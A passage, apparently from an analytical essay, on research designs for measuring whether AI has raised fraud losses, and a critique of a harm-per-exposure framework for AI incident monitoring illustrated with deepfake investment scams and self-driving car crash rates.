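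This is still weak evidence against an AI effect, because the comparison group, "all other fraud", consists mostly of investment scams, in which criminals also use fake celebrity videos and chatbots. If AI increased both groups by the same proportion, the ratio would not change. A better comparison group would be a fraud in which persuasion and impersonation hardly matter, such as stealing card details with a device fitted to a petrol pump.

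Hao and colleagues found far more AI writing in spam than in business email compromise. If AI-written messages increase losses, then losses from frauds that start with bulk spam should have grown faster since 2022 than losses from business email compromise, after allowing for any earlier difference in their trends.

#### Comparing languages

Before ChatGPT, many fraudsters could already write fluent English, but those targeting Finns or Hungarians often had to rely on clumsy translations, which gave victims a warning. If AI increases fraud by making text more fluent, fraud should have risen more since ChatGPT's release in countries with smaller languages. For example, if losses rose by 60% in a small-language country and 20% in an English-speaking one, the relative effect would be 1.60 ÷ 1.20, or about 1.33, meaning that losses in the first country rose by a third relative to those in the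 second.

This design removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a boom in cryptocurrency. It doesn't remove the effects of national differences in bank refunds, payment systems or policing, and the falls in Australia and Britain suggest that these can be large. Using many countries would help, as would comparing language communities within one country that share the same banks and complaint form.

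#### A control series in the same database

The last design tests whether a rise in complaints comes from changes in recording. As a control, an analyst picks a type of complaint that comes through the same website and contributors as the scam under study, but concerns conduct that AI doesn't make easier. A better complaint form would raise both counts. If scam complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,800 and control complaints from 1,000 to 1,500, dividing 1.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, so scam complaints are 20% higher than the change in the form would explain.

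The control must actually have undergone the same recording changes as the series being tested. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of the FTC's travel complaints that mentioned a loss tripled, probably because of a change in recording, while the share for imposter scams hardly moved. An analyst who used travel complaints as the control for loss reports would have found a large but false fall in imposter scams. It is therefore best to use several controls and check that they moved together in the pre-AI period, especially when the FTC's website changed in 2020.

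Such studies are scarce. None of the impact studies that Lai and colleagues reviewed followed a harm over time or compared groups that AI had affected to different degrees. The closest study for fraud is Grosz and Raval's before-and-after comparison, which isolates the effect of a complaint form, not of AI.

### Harm, exposure and the option to abstain

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) have a more modest aim in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They use whatever public data exist to try to determine whether a particular AI-related harm is growing faster or slower than people's exposure to it, and they accept that it may be impossible to tell.

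The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm, H, and total exposure, E, for two periods, where exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. Dividing H by E gives harm per exposure, and the two trends determine which of four classes the case belongs to.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
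|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The division changes the result for self-driving cars in the United States. Recorded crashes with injury or damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, so the case is "mitigating" even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

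The analyst grades the evidence for each estimate. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst labels the case "unclassifiable" instead of giving an estimate. This is better than treating missing data as zero or filling the gap with a number that nobody can defend.

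#### Deepfake investment scams

In one worked case, Mengesha and colleagues tried to find how many of the US residents exposed to investment scams with AI-generated video, images or voices lost money in 2024 and in 2025. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The 13 matching entries for 2024 described between 13 and 1,101 victims in total, and the 21 for 2025 described between 23 and 970,166. The upper figure for 2025 is more than 40,000 times the lower one, so these counts are useful mainly as a minimum.

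Investment fraud complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. But only the 2025 report includes a count of complaints that mentioned AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Mengesha and colleagues considered a broader group, the cryptocurrency investment scams that the FBI associates with synthetic media. Dividing those complaints by a reporting rate of 4.8% gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. These are at best upper limits on the number of deepfake victims, since nobody knows how many of the scams involved a deepfake. Because the same reporting rate is used for both years, the estimated number of victims grows by the same percentage as the number of complaints.

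Exposure was even harder to measure. The right measure would be the number of deepfake investment pitches that reached Americans, including the ones people ignored, but no one records that. Security companies report large increases in deepfakes, such as a fourfold rise from 2023 to 2024, but they are counting other things in other places. The number of Americans online has barely changed, and it doesn't show how many scams each of them sees.

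Mengesha and colleagues concluded that harm and exposure were probably both rising, but they couldn't tell which was rising faster, so they called the case unclassifiable. They added that exposure had more likely than not grown faster, which would mean people were getting better at spotting these scams. Their evidence hardly supports even this tentative claim, so calling the case unclassifiable is the sounder conclusion.

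Even a confident classification would not have shown whether fraud as a whole is higher than it would have been without AI. Both years come after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison covers only how AI-related harm is changing. If deepfake scams just took victims from older investment scams, AI-related harm would rise while total losses stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues recognise this, saying that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI displaces.

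#### When biases cancel

The framework relies on trends because, as Mengesha and colleagues write, "stable sources of bias and uncertainty cancel out" between periods measured in the same way. Bias cancels out if the database captures the same share of the harm in both periods, but a fixed measurement protocol can't guarantee that. Victims may become more willing to complain even if an agency keeps the same form, categories and staff.

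A modest change in willingness to report can reverse a classification. Suppose true harm rises by 20% while exposure rises by 40%. Harm per exposure falls by 14%, so the case is classified as "mitigating". If the reporting rate also rises from 5% to 7%, recorded harm rises by 68%, recorded harm per exposure rises by 20%, and the case is classified as "escalating".

The IC3 figures may contain a change of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues describe IC3's methodology as stable, but investment complaints rose by about half in a single year while the average loss fell from roughly $137,000 to $118,000. Scammers may have moved on to people with less money, or more victims of smaller frauds may have started to report them. We can't tell which from the totals.

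The claim about uncertainty is weaker than the one about bias. Errors cancel only if they are the same in both periods, but the framework's own calculation treats them as independent, so they add up. The calculation gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, where a factor of 2 means the true value is probably between half and twice the estimate. It then draws thousands of random combinations and counts how often each class comes up. In a case about chatbots' responses to people at risk of self-harm, the factors are 2 for each year's harm and 1.5 for each year's exposure. Together they make the trend in harm per exposure uncertain by a factor of about 3.1, more than any of the four estimates.

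If the errors really were shared between years, this calculation would be too cautious, and more cases would be classifiable than it suggests.
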